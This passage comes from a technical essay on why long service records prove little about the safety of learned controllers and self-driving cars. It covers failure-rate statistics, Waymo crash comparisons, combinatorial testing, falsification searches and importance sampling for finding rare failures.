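*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only one in aerospace to kill crew on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. NASA remained interested in adaptive control afterward. Its Space Launch System rocket has a simpler adaptive system, which supplements a fixed-gain controller with limited adaptation. In 2013, NASA tested this system on an F/A-18 jet that flew more than 100 simulated rocket trajectories.

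### Neural networks that train while in use

The MH-96 adjusted one gain for each axis, while a neural network may adjust thousands of weights. *A neural network approach to ship track-keeping control* (Zhang, Hearn and Sen, 1996) describes an early neural network controller for ships, tested only in simulation. It used the rudder to keep a ship on its track and heading. It had no earlier training and no teacher to copy, and it adjusted its weights as it steered, according to how far the ship was from its track and heading.

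Zhang, Hearn and Sen tested this kind of controller on three simulated tasks with random wind and noisy measurements, and reported robust performance. Wind and changes of course give a network plenty of errors to learn from. A long passage on one heading in calm water would be a harder test, because the readings would hardly vary and many changes to the network's weights would have no effect on the error. If a small bias caused one of those changes, nothing would move the weights back until the weather or the course changed.

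NASA also flew a modified F-15 fighter with neural networks that adjusted themselves in flight. In some trials, engineers simulated a damaged control surface to see whether the network could compensate. Such trials are good evidence of how a network adapts to a sudden change, but they provide little evidence of what happens to its weights over months of uneventful flying.

A network that trains in use can also fail without any bias. Suppose one weight affects steering in both calm and rough water, and its best value is 1 in calm water and 3 in rough water. The controller has learned the value 3 and then spends 1,000 steps in calm water, each of which moves the weight 1% of the remaining distance to 1. The weight ends up at about 1.0001. Every adjustment was right for the conditions at the time, but the controller has lost what it learned in rough water. A larger network can keep separate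 weights for the two conditions, but only to the extent that training in calm water doesn't change the rough-water weights.

### Learners that improve and then collapse

Long training can damage both what a network has learned and its ability to learn more. It can leave a unit like the one in the faulty autopilot from the third section outputting zero for every input it receives, and ordinary training then can't make the unit active again. A network can lose many units this way and still perform well, until conditions change and it has too few working units left to adapt.

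Dohare and colleagues showed that this kind of decline happens in practice. Networks they trained on a long series of tasks gradually became worse at learning new ones, and simulated walking robots trained by reinforcement learning could improve for a long time and then get much worse as training continued. One of their remedies is to keep replacing a few little-used units with new random ones. This preserves the ability to learn, but the controller keeps changing, so engineers can't test it once and approve it.

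Developers who train a controller in simulation can save earlier versions and return to the best one if a later version performs much worse. This is harder with a controller that trains at sea, because the crew would first have to notice the decline, and in calm water even a badly degraded controller might still hold its course.

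## Why does a long record of good service prove so little?

A long run without failures puts an upper limit on a controller's failure rate, but that limit is much higher than most people would guess. It also applies only to the version of the controller that was running and the conditions it ran in.

### The rule of three

Suppose a controller has the same small chance p of failing in every hour, regardless of what happened earlier. Its chance of running for n hours without a failure is (1 - p)^n, which is very close to e^(-pn). If p is 3/n, that chance is e^(-3), or about 5%. A controller with a failure rate above 3/n would have less than a 5% chance of a clean record, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the rate.

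| Hours without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | One failure in |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 per 1,000 hours | 2 weeks |
| 1 million | 3 per million hours | 38 years |
| 3 billion | 1 per billion hours | 114,000 years |

A ship that sails nonstop takes six weeks to log 1,000 hours. If nothing goes wrong in that time, its controller could still fail every two weeks on average. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the record can't show that. A controller that fails once in n hours on average has a 37% chance of running n hours without a failure, so it is a mistake to assume, as people often do, that n clean hours mean failures come less than once in n hours.

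The last row of the table shows the aviation target, where regulators want no more than about one catastrophic failure of an aircraft system per billion flight hours. Ten thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would need a century to log the three billion hours without a failure required to show that a system meets this target. A single failure in that time would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the test would have to run for more than fifty additional years.

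### Two ways around the billion hours

Engineers have looked for ways to avoid such long tests. Butler and Finelli examined the main ones in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and concluded that none works for life-critical software.

Reliability growth models predict future failure rates from how the rate has fallen as programmers fixed faults. Butler and Finelli showed that these models still need far too much testing to establish very low failure rates.

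Engineers can also have separate teams write several versions of a program, so that the machine fails only if the versions fail together. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and do so independently, they fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. But if just 1% of one version's failures coincide with the other's, they fail together once in 10 million hours, which is a thousand times as often. Ruling this out by experiment would mean testing the pair for about as long as a single program with the same target failure rate. Two networks trained on the same data are also unlikely to fail independently, because the same combinations of inputs are missing from the training of both.

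Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the reliability required of critical software is often impossible to achieve, and even more often impossible to demonstrate. They also treated this as a prediction problem. Suppose an assessor starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is only 50%. The assessor can predict with 95% confidence that there will be no failure for only about the next t/19 hours, which is less than three weeks after a year without a failure.

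According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

The same problem applies to conventional software. Nobody has tested an airliner's software for three billion hours, and regulators accept it partly because of how engineers designed, reviewed and analysed it. A learned controller has to meet the same statistical demands with less evidence of that kind, because reviewers can't read its weights as they would read code.

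### 275 million miles

Road deaths occur at a higher rate than the aviation target, but they are still rare per mile driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show they were at least as safe as human drivers. Americans were driving nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on the roads in 2013, a rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance the cars would have to drive without a death, 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to drive that far.

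If one death occurs, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below a limit, takes nearly a hundred deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. The RAND version of Kalra and Paddock's report puts them at 77 per 100 million miles, so fewer than 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show a rate below that.

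When Kalra and Paddock wrote, the most experienced developer had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the calculation. But they haven't necessarily passed the test, because Waymo doesn't report deaths separately from serious injuries and acknowledges that it has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths. The miles also come from several cities and many software releases, whereas the 3/n bound assumes identical trials.

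### Hours that are not independent

The conditions a controller meets in one hour are usually very similar to those in the next. Suppose a ship logs 1,000 hours without a failure, including three storms. Those hours are good evidence of how the controller performs in calm water, but they include only three tests of how it performs in storms. A controller that fails in 63% of storms has a 5% chance of getting through three of them, so the record can't rule out failure in most storms. Taking a reading every second doesn't help, because the storm readings still come from the same three storms.

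A service record may omit some conditions entirely. One that covers only May to September contains no ice, however long it is. Waymo notes that the cities in its comparison get no appreciable snow, so the comparison has almost no data on driving in snow. It also leaves out freeways.

### A new city

Moving a fleet to a new place can change its failure rate even if the software stays the same. Suppose a car fails whenever a tram turns across its path in thick fog. In its first city, the car drives one mile in 1,000 in thick fog, and a tram turns across its path once in 100,000 miles. If fog and trams are independent, the car meets both together once in 100 million miles.

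The company then opens in a city where fog and turning trams are each ten times as common. There the combination comes up once every million miles, a hundred times as often as before.

Suppose the fleet drives 100,000 miles a week. After almost four years in the first city, it has covered 20 million miles, and there is an 82% chance that it has never met the combination. If it hasn't, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of one failure in 6.7 million miles. The calculation is correct, but it applies only to the first city. In the new city, the actual rate is nearly seven times that bound, and the first failure comes after ten weeks on average.

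### New software, and one program in every car

Strictly speaking, the record also starts over with each update, because retraining can replace one fault with another. Waymo says its cars now drive more than 4 million miles a week. Even at that pace, it would have to leave its software unchanged for about 16 months to collect 275 million miles on one version.

Miles driven before a software update can still be useful evidence, since the update may leave most of the car's behaviour unchanged. Waymo pools miles from different releases because splitting them into smaller groups would make each comparison less precise. It notes that researchers also pool data when they study automatic braking systems from several manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for estimating average past performance, but it gives less assurance about the latest version, for which Waymo relies on separate tests before release.

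Shared software, which led two Waymo cars to hit the same pickup truck, also makes a fleet's clean record weaker evidence of safety. Compare two fleets of 100 cars with the same average failure rate. In the first, cars fail separately, with one failure every million fleet miles on average. In the second, all 100 cars fail together once every 100 million fleet miles on average, for example during a citywide loss of signals. After 10 million fleet miles, the first fleet has probably had about ten failures, while the second has a 90% chance of having had none.

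### What the robotaxi record establishes

Robotaxis' record is nevertheless strong evidence about ordinary crashes. The latest peer-reviewed comparison is by a team that includes Waymo researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 and found significantly lower rates than for human drivers in all three outcomes studied: crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag opening, and with a suspected serious injury or worse. For collisions between vehicles at intersections, the rate of injury crashes was 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and the rate of airbag crashes was 91% lower (76% to 98%).

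Waymo has since extended the comparison to its 271.3 million miles. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The published percentages imply three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Allowing for chance in so small a count, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, which is still very large.

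These are Waymo's own figures, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, reached a similar result using a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the description of every crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 crashes that met or might have met this test. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a ratio of 0.32 (confidence interval 0.25 to 0.40). The work is a preprint and the judgements are subjective, but insurance claims also show a lower rate for Waymo. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury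 claims than human drivers.

Robotaxi crashes injure people less often than human drivers' crashes partly because many robotaxis are empty at the time. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that, among crashes above a severity threshold, someone was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers. Counting only driverless cars with people in them raised the 28% to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Empty cars can't explain the whole safety record, though, because airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which airbags opened also fell by about 82%.

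The good record has also carried over to new places so far. In Atlanta, Waymo (2026) reported 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over its first 5.4 million miles. Early figures from a new city can also make the cars look less safe than they are. In Teoh and colleagues' data, Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% above the human rate, but that was based on two crashes. Waymo now reports 84% fewer injury crashes there after 21 million miles.

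### What the record leaves open

The same sources show that the evidence quickly gets weaker as the events get rarer. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in the 50 million miles they studied. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had 1.1 on average over Waymo's distance, and a 33% chance of having none. By the 3/n rule, Waymo's record is compatible with a fatal crash rate almost three times the human rate. In Atlanta, Waymo had no serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1.2, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a 30% chance of the same result.

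If a particular kind of failure has never happened in 271.3 million miles, and those miles were all comparable, the upper bound on its rate is about one in 90 million miles. Such a failure can't have been a common danger under past conditions. But at 4 million miles a week, a failure exactly at that bound would happen about every five months. A rate of one in 90 million miles is within the range Cruise estimated for its pedestrian-dragging accident.

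The bound also applies to only one kind of failure at a time, and many rare kinds together can make failure more common. It doesn't limit how severe a failure could be. A fleet could be much safer on average than human drivers and still contain a fault that injures many people on one day.

An average can also hide who bears the risk. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, argues that overall failure rates miss "risk hot-spots", such as when danger shifts from one group of people to another. In Teoh and colleagues' data, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, but with only three crashes, the uncertainty interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's larger data set now shows 86% fewer cyclist injury crashes. The worry about cyclists was apparently unfounded, but finding that out took several times as many miles, and detecting a hazard confined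 to rarer situations would take even more.

### Starting from what engineers already know

Developers begin road testing with results from simulation, test tracks and earlier versions. Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine these results with a driving record. An assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate beforehand, then reduces the probability of rates that would have made the observed record unlikely. But hardly anyone can honestly assign a probability to every possible rate, and the answer can depend heavily on details the assessor has made up.

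*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examines the case where an expert can state only a claim and a level of confidence in it. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses. In the worst case, the remaining 1% is the probability that the system fails every time. The chance of failure on the next use is then about 1%, and nearly all of it comes from the expert's doubt.

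Strigini, Zhao and colleagues have applied this approach, called conservative Bayesian inference, to road tests of self-driving cars. The assessor states only a few beliefs, and the calculation uses the starting probabilities that fit them and give the least favourable answer.

For example, let L be the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, and suppose an assessor is 90% confident before testing that a car's rate is no more than L/10. In the worst case, the 90% sits exactly at L/10, and the other 10% sits just above L, where a clean record has the most trouble ruling it out. After n miles without a death, the assessor's confidence that the rate is no higher than L is at least:

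0.9 × e^(-nL/10) / (0.9 × e^(-nL/10) + 0.1 × e^(-nL))

This reaches 95% after 76 million miles, compared with 275 million from the 3/n rule. Other starting levels give very different answers:

| Confidence beforehand that the rate is at most L/10 | Clean miles needed for 95% confidence that it is at most L |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 70% | 214 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

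An assessor who is only 50% confident beforehand would need slightly more miles than under the simple rule. The method reduces the miles needed only when the earlier evidence is fairly strong. The aviation target is still impractical to demonstrate, because even an assessor with 90% confidence beforehand in a rate ten times lower than the target would need 830 million clean hours.

A clean record is a better sign of future reliability if the assessor already had some confidence that the controller can't fail under the stated conditions. With no earlier evidence, a controller that has run for t hours without failing has a 50% chance of doing the same for another t hours. If the assessor was 50% sure beforehand that it couldn't fail, that chance is at least 83%. If the assessor was 90% sure, it is at least 97%.

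The result then depends on whether the initial 90% confidence is justified, because the method guards against bad guesses about the other probabilities but takes that figure as given. On one version of the software, Waymo's fleet would take 16 months to drive 275 million miles and about 19 weeks to drive 76 million. Good service from the previous version could justify much of the 90% confidence, but only if the developer can also show that retraining hasn't introduced a new fault.

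## How can testers find failing combinations before they occur in use?

A rare combination may take years to occur in ordinary service. Testers can look for it much sooner by choosing the conditions themselves, usually in a simulator, where a collision does no harm. They need a good way to choose, because there are far too many combinations to test every one.

### Covering every pair

Suppose a ship's controller has twelve inputs, and a tester picks five levels of each, such as five wind strengths. That gives 5^12, or about 244 million, combinations. At one simulated test a second, trying them all would take nearly eight years.

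Testers need far fewer tests if every failure depends on only two or three inputs having particular values, whatever the other inputs are. Twelve inputs form 66 pairs, and each pair has 25 possible combinations of values, which makes 1,650 combinations. The same calculation gives 27,500 combinations for triples. Each test covers 66 of the pair combinations and 220 of the triple combinations, so if no combination were repeated, 25 tests would cover all the pairs and 125 would cover all the triples. In practice, tests repeat some combinations. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, estimate that this overlap can double or triple the number of tests, which still means fewer than 400 for the triples.

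Testers call a list that includes every combination of a given size a covering array. NIST, the American standards agency, gives an array of five tests that covers every pair for four inputs with two values each. For a freighter, it could look like this:

| Test | Cargo | Speed | Wind | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty | Slow | Ahead | Deep |
| 2 | Empty | Fast | Astern | Shallow |
| 3 | Loaded | Slow | Astern | Shallow |
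| 4 | Loaded | Fast | Ahead | Shallow |
| 5 | Loaded | Fast | Astern | Deep |

Any two columns contain all four pairs of values. But no test has the ship empty and slow with the wind astern, which was the freighter's unfamiliar combination in the first section. The five tests miss 12 of the 32 possible triples. Eight tests can cover every triple, while testing every full combination takes 16.

### How many conditions does a failure need?

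Kuhn and colleagues examined 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies of other software. Most failures required only one or two conditions, and none required more than six. Among 109 recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs of conditions would have revealed 97% of the faults. Testing pairs was less effective for the Remote Agent, software that planned operations for the spacecraft Deep Space 1. It revealed over 80% of certain faults in the software's planning, but only about half of those in its engine and interface.

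NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* recommends covering combinations of four to six values, but warns that this doesn't guarantee finding every defect. For twelve inputs with five possible values each, covering all four-value combinations takes at least 625 tests, and covering all six-value combinations takes at least 15,625. That many tests can be run in a fast simulator but not on a real ship.

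The evidence probably makes failures look somewhat simpler than they are. A failure that needs ten conditions is less likely to happen and harder to explain when it does, so databases will record fewer such failures with their causes. The researchers could count the conditions in only 109 of the 342 medical recalls, because the others lacked enough detail.

There is also a good reason the pattern might not hold for neural networks. Hand-written code mostly makes decisions with if-statements, which usually check a few variables each, whereas a unit in a network can add up all its inputs. Suppose a unit like the one in the faulty autopilot has twelve inputs between -1 and 1, and the controller goes wrong whenever their sum is above 8. Even if ten inputs are at 1, the other two can be at -1, which makes the sum exactly 8, so it takes eleven values to guarantee the failure. An array that covers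 every group of six values could miss it.

With five evenly spaced levels per input, about one combination in 5,000 makes this unit fail. If the tests in a four-way array were spread like random ones, 1,500 of them would have about a one-in-four chance of including a failure, which is no better than random testing for this fault.

Testers also have to divide continuous inputs into levels, as *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) notes. They then assume that one value in each level represents the rest. This assumption is risky for a network, since Zhou and Sun made Apollo miss an obstacle by adding a single lidar point to a scan.

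*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) uses covering arrays to test cars with learned perception, but warns that a fault may require a combination of more conditions than the array covers. It also suggests that a network's training data or structure may make it sensitive to particular combinations of objects' properties. According to *TestifAI* (2026), earlier combinatorial tests of deep learning aimed for variety and coverage, and didn't model how interactions affect a network's behaviour. Nobody seems to have counted how many conditions combine to cause failures in learned controllers, as Kuhn and colleagues did for ordinary software, so it's unclear whether testing combinations of six conditions is enough.

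Some testers have tried to cover combinations of activity inside the network instead of combinations of inputs. *M³-Test* (2026), a paper on networks that answer questions about pictures, cites evidence that more coverage of this kind doesn't necessarily reveal more defects. It judges tests by the failures they expose, which is a better measure.

### Searching for a way to fail

Testers normally choose all the tests in a covering array in advance, so a near miss in one test doesn't influence the choice of the next. The array also doesn't specify the order of events, and Kuhn and colleagues warned that it may work less well for real-time software for that reason. An automated search can use near misses to choose later tests, and it can try different orders of events. Engineers call this search falsification because it tries to disprove the claim that the system always meets a given requirement.

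The tester first expresses the requirement as a distance from failure. For the example plant in the fourth section, the controller must keep x below 2.5, the point of no return. The distance is 2.5 minus the highest x in a simulated run, and a negative distance means failure. An optimiser then changes the conditions, runs the simulation again and keeps changes that reduce the distance.

Suppose wind now adds to x at each step. A gust adds 0.45 and occurs in one step out of 10, while a squall adds 1.2 and occurs in one step out of 1,000. The plant starts at x = 0, and the controller cancels as much of x as its actuator allows. A search over three steps might go like this:

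| Wind in each step | Highest x | Distance from failure | Chance of this sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gust, calm, squall | 1.20 | 1.30 | 1 in 11,000 |
| Gust, squall, squall | 2.19 | 0.31 | 1 in 10 million |
| Squall, squall, squall | 3.27 | -0.77 | 1 in 1 billion |
| Squall, squall, gust | 2.52 | -0.02 | 1 in 10 million |

The controller keeps control in both of the first two runs but comes much closer to failure in the second, which the optimiser detects from the distance. Adding a third squall causes loss of control. Control is also lost when a gust replaces the third squall, and that sequence is 100 times as likely as the one with three squalls. If the gust comes first, the plant can still recover, so the order matters too.

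Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in 2015 to test software that prevents collisions between aircraft. In a typical version, a learning program chooses the disturbance at each step and receives a score based on the logarithm of that disturbance's probability. If the run ends without a failure, the program also receives a penalty that grows with how far the run was from failure. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if the penalty is large enough, the most likely failure gets the best score.

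That likelihood is only as accurate as the tester's assumptions about the weather. If one squall raised the chance of another in the next step from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the last sequence in the table would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring instead of 1 in 10 million. The likelihood of one path also doesn't give the total risk, since thousands of less likely paths might add up to a greater risk.

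The search works best when the distance shrinks gradually as the system approaches failure. If a single stray lidar point makes an obstacle vanish, the run before it may look safe, so the optimiser can't tell which changes lead towards the failure. It may also settle on a sequence that no small change can make worse, although a very different one would cause a failure. Failures may therefore exist even when the search finds none.

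### A shadow on the runway

Testers may want to find the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions as well as individual failures. *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis* (He, Yu and colleagues) describes SYSAI, a NASA tool that searches for this boundary. SYSAI builds a statistical model of the test results so far, which takes little computing power to run. It uses the model to choose the next test, then updates the model with the result. Because it concentrates its tests near the boundary, it needs fewer of them than an even grid would.

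He and colleagues used SYSAI to test a system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A network looks at images from a camera on the wing and estimates the plane's distance from the centre line and its heading. A simple controller with a fixed gain then turns these estimates into steering commands. They ran all the tests in the X-Plane flight simulator.

The researchers varied the images' brightness and contrast together, and each run lasted 1,500 images. The boundary between good and bad settings wasn't a straight line, so separate limits on brightness and contrast would describe it poorly. In most failed runs, the plane veered left onto the grass.

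The testers also ran the system at different times of day in clear weather. The training images came from 9 a.m., and the plane did well from about then until 1 p.m. After that its success rate dropped sharply, because the wing began to cast a shadow on the runway. Clear afternoons are ordinary at an airport, but the training images apparently never included the shadow.

This test worked only because X-Plane draws shadows. In a simulator without them, the system might have passed every afternoon test, and a longer search wouldn't have helped. A search covers only the conditions that somebody has chosen to vary and any others the simulator happens to include, such as fuel level. In one failed run of the brightness experiment, the plane never left the start of the runway because its engine had run out of fuel.

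In another experiment, a black square ten pixels wide represented dirt or an insect on the lens. At most positions it did little harm, but near the horizon or the front wheel it made the steering much worse. A tester who tried only a few positions could easily have missed this. The researchers didn't test the square together with the afternoon shadow, so a speck that is harmless in the morning might still worsen the steering later in the day.

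### Estimating how often failures happen

A developer who finds a failure also needs to know how often it would happen in use. The share of failures among deliberately difficult tests is far too high an estimate. Importance sampling corrects it by giving each test a weight:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × sum of (p(x) / q(x)) × c

Here n is the number of tests and x is the set of conditions in one of them. Those conditions occur naturally with probability p(x), and the tester chose them with probability q(x). The result c is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

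For example, suppose one voyage in 1,000 meets a storm, and the controller fails in 10% of storms but never in calm weather. The true failure rate is one voyage in 10,000.

Now suppose the tester simulates 1,000 voyages and puts storms in half of them. About 50 of the 500 stormy voyages will end in failure. Each counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a failure, so the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or one in 10,000. Its typical error is about 14%. Random testing would need more than 500,000 voyages to be as accurate.

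The method becomes unreliable if the tester misjudges which conditions cause failures. Suppose the controller also fails on one calm voyage in 10,000, for an unrelated reason. The true failure rate is then about two in 10,000. There is a 95% chance that none of the 500 calm tests will include the new failure, and the estimate will then be about half the true rate. If one does, that failure gets a weight of about 2, and the estimate is about ten times too high. Estimates from many repeated sets of tests would still average out to the true rate, but hardly any of them would be close to it.

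### Learning from weaker versions

In the storm example, the tester already knew which conditions were dangerous. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network to find such conditions. They tested two kinds of learned controller in simulation. One drove a car around randomly generated tracks and failed if the car hit a wall. The other had to keep a human figure standing, starting from a random pose, and failed if the figure fell.

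After about 300,000 training runs, the typical humanoid controller fell once in 110,000 runs. That is too few failures to teach a network what causes them. Earlier versions of the controller fell much more often, so the researchers used the records of those falls from training to train a failure predictor. The predictor estimated the chance of failure from a starting condition and some information about the controller, such as how far its training had progressed.

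Testers can search for failures with a model that predicts how risky each starting condition is. They draw many starting conditions at random, run the controller from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeat this until it fails. The model only needs to rank the starting conditions well, even if it gets the overall failure rate wrong. Failures of a weaker controller can help with this ranking, because a pose that unbalances one is often difficult for a better controller too.

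To estimate the failure rate, they used importance sampling. They showed that testers should ideally oversample each starting condition in proportion to the square root of its failure probability, so a condition 100 times as likely to fail as another should be oversampled ten times as much. In practice, they drew starting conditions from the natural distribution, accepted each with a probability based on its predicted risk, and corrected the estimate for those they rejected.

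The gains were very large:

| | Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random runs to find one failure (median) | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Runs with the predictor (median) | 5 | 33 |
| Median speed-up | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Random runs to estimate the failure rate | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Runs with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The first three rows come from five trained controllers for each task. For the last two rows, the estimate had to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. Random testing took about 77 hours to find a humanoid failure, while searching with the predictor took six minutes. Even with the 70 minutes spent training the predictor, the search was 61 times as fast.

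A simpler method is to rerun every starting condition that caused a failure during training. This often found failures in the humanoid controllers with less effort than random testing. But one of the five humanoid controllers passed all of its reruns and still failed from other starting conditions, and the driving controllers also passed all of theirs.

The predictor also helped the researchers choose between 50 versions of the humanoid controller from different points in its training. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it couldn't show which of those was best. Using the predictor, the researchers picked a version that was over three times as reliable as the one they would have chosen by random testing.

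This method depends on the finished controller failing in roughly the same ways as its weaker versions. Uesato and colleagues could check their estimates by brute force, using 5 million runs for the car and 20 million for the humanoid, because failures were still frequent enough. Nobody could use brute force to check an estimate of one failure in a billion hours. If late training introduced a new fault, the predictor might assign a low risk to the conditions that trigger it, and the estimate could miss the fault just as it missed the calm-weather failure above.

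Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, tried the predictor on a car's learned brake controller and found that the predictor's performance varied a lot with how training had gone. A controller doesn't improve steadily during training, so its earlier failures may be of little use in predicting its later ones.

One proposed method is to fit a probability distribution to the starting conditions that caused failures, then draw new tests from it. Testers can add cases from experts or real accidents to the same data. In one experiment, a car had to stop for an obstacle on a road with a slippery patch. Over ten searches, random testing took an average of 30,298 runs to find a failure, compared with 24 for the predictor and six for the fitted distribution. The random searches varied widely, from 518 runs to 131,188.

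Feng and colleagues (2023) took a related approach to testing self-driving cars in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. They trained the surrounding traffic to make dangerous moves at critical moments. Almost every moment of ordinary driving is uneventful and useless for this training, so they removed those moments from the data and joined up the critical ones. They then recovered the natural accident rate with the same weighting as in importance sampling. They reported that this made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast, and they tried it with a real car on test tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic. Even with a real car, the estimated accident rate still depended on how well their model of ordinary traffic matched actual drivers.

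### Could any controller have coped?

A search for the worst outcome will often find conditions that are too hard. In the wind example, the controller applied its full correction after the first squall, and only a controller that knew the squalls were coming could have done better. Some of the braking failures may be similar. Approach speeds averaged 35 miles an hour with a standard deviation of 9, so about one car in 31,600 arrived at over 71, which is close to the failure rate in random testing. If most of the failures involved these very fast cars, some may have been impossible to avoid on a slippery road.

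Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, search instead for the largest avoidable loss. Their method, REGUARD, compares two scores under the same sequence of conditions:

regret = best achievable score - controller's score

Regret measures how much worse the tested controller does than the best possible one, so it is small in conditions where every controller does badly. Nobody can calculate the best possible score exactly, so the researchers approximate it with the best result from several established methods. The true regret can therefore be larger than their estimate. A learning program then searches for the conditions that maximise this estimate.

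Researchers tested the search method REGUARD on three controllers that manage computer networks rather than vehicles. Pensieve chooses the quality of streamed video, Sage sets how fast a computer sends data, and Park distributes jobs among servers. REGUARD found conditions under which they lost 43% to 64% of the achievable performance. Sage's average loss was 63.8%, compared with 1.7% under normal conditions. The losses REGUARD found were larger than those found by competing search methods, 1.6 times as large for Sage and about six or seven times as large for the other two.

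Park is a good example of a controller failing when familiar conditions come in an unfamiliar order. After a short burst of large jobs followed by a stream of small ones, it sent 97% of the small jobs to slow servers. Across all the difficult workloads, it sent 76% of jobs to one slow server, although at least one fast server was idle when it made 98% of its decisions. Under normal workloads, it sent only 5.6% of jobs to that slow server.

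The researchers turned their findings into short rules that adjust the controller's action when it reaches a risky state. The first set of rules removed 79% to 85% of the performance gap. They then searched again for failures of the protected controller and wrote new rules from the combined results. After three rounds, the search could find an average loss of only 3.8% for Sage. The first rules also helped in difficult conditions produced by other search methods. This is a reassuring check, because testing the rules only on failures from the same search could easily overstate their benefit.

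REGUARD also addresses the common objection that simulated failures may be impossible in reality. Some methods attack a network by altering its input readings directly. Hè and colleagues point out that this can produce contradictory readings, such as a data link that delivers at full speed while losing a huge share of its packets. The equivalent for a ship would be a compass heading that stays fixed while the turn-rate sensor reports a fast turn. REGUARD instead changes the outside conditions, within limits that the operator sets, and lets the simulated system produce the readings. Limits that are too tight exclude rare conditions that do happen, while limits that are too loose fill the results with conditions that never will.

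For a car, the result also depends on when the test begins. A test of the Tempe crash that started when Uber's software recognised the danger would show almost no regret, because by then no controller could have stopped the car in time. A test that started when the sensors first detected Herzberg, more than four seconds earlier, would show that her death was avoidable. Even an early test would miss a weakness that the controller shares with all the controllers it is compared against.

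### Simulators that learn from recordings

Engineers have usually built driving simulators by hand, which limits the variety of scenes. A world model is a network that learns from recordings to predict what a vehicle's sensors will show next, given what the vehicle does. A tester can use it as a simulator to generate scenes that nobody has filmed. Wayve's GAIA-2 (2025), for example, generates matching video for several cameras and lets the user set the weather, the time of day and the positions of other vehicles.

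World models could add a lot of visual detail that hand-built simulators lack. But they learn from recorded driving, so their training data may lack the same combinations as a driving network's. A world model trained on recordings like Waymo's might mispredict the motion of the towed pickup in Phoenix, as the cars did. If it showed the pickup moving out of the way, the car would pass a test it should have failed.

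*WM-Cov* (2026) proposes a measure of how thoroughly a set of tests from such a simulator covers the possible scenarios. It labels each scenario by its operating conditions, the interaction between road users, the level of risk, the behaviour, the type of failure and whether the outcome is valid as evidence. The last label is needed because a generated scene can look convincing but be physically impossible. The score is a weighted average of how many individual labels appear and how many selected pairs of labels appear together.

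Suppose there are three categories with five labels each. Five tests can include every label, but they cover only 15 of the 75 pairs. If label coverage and pair coverage count equally, the score is 60%. Twenty-five well-chosen tests can cover every pair and score 100%, but they include only 25 of the 125 possible triples.

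## Can one prove that no failing combination exists?

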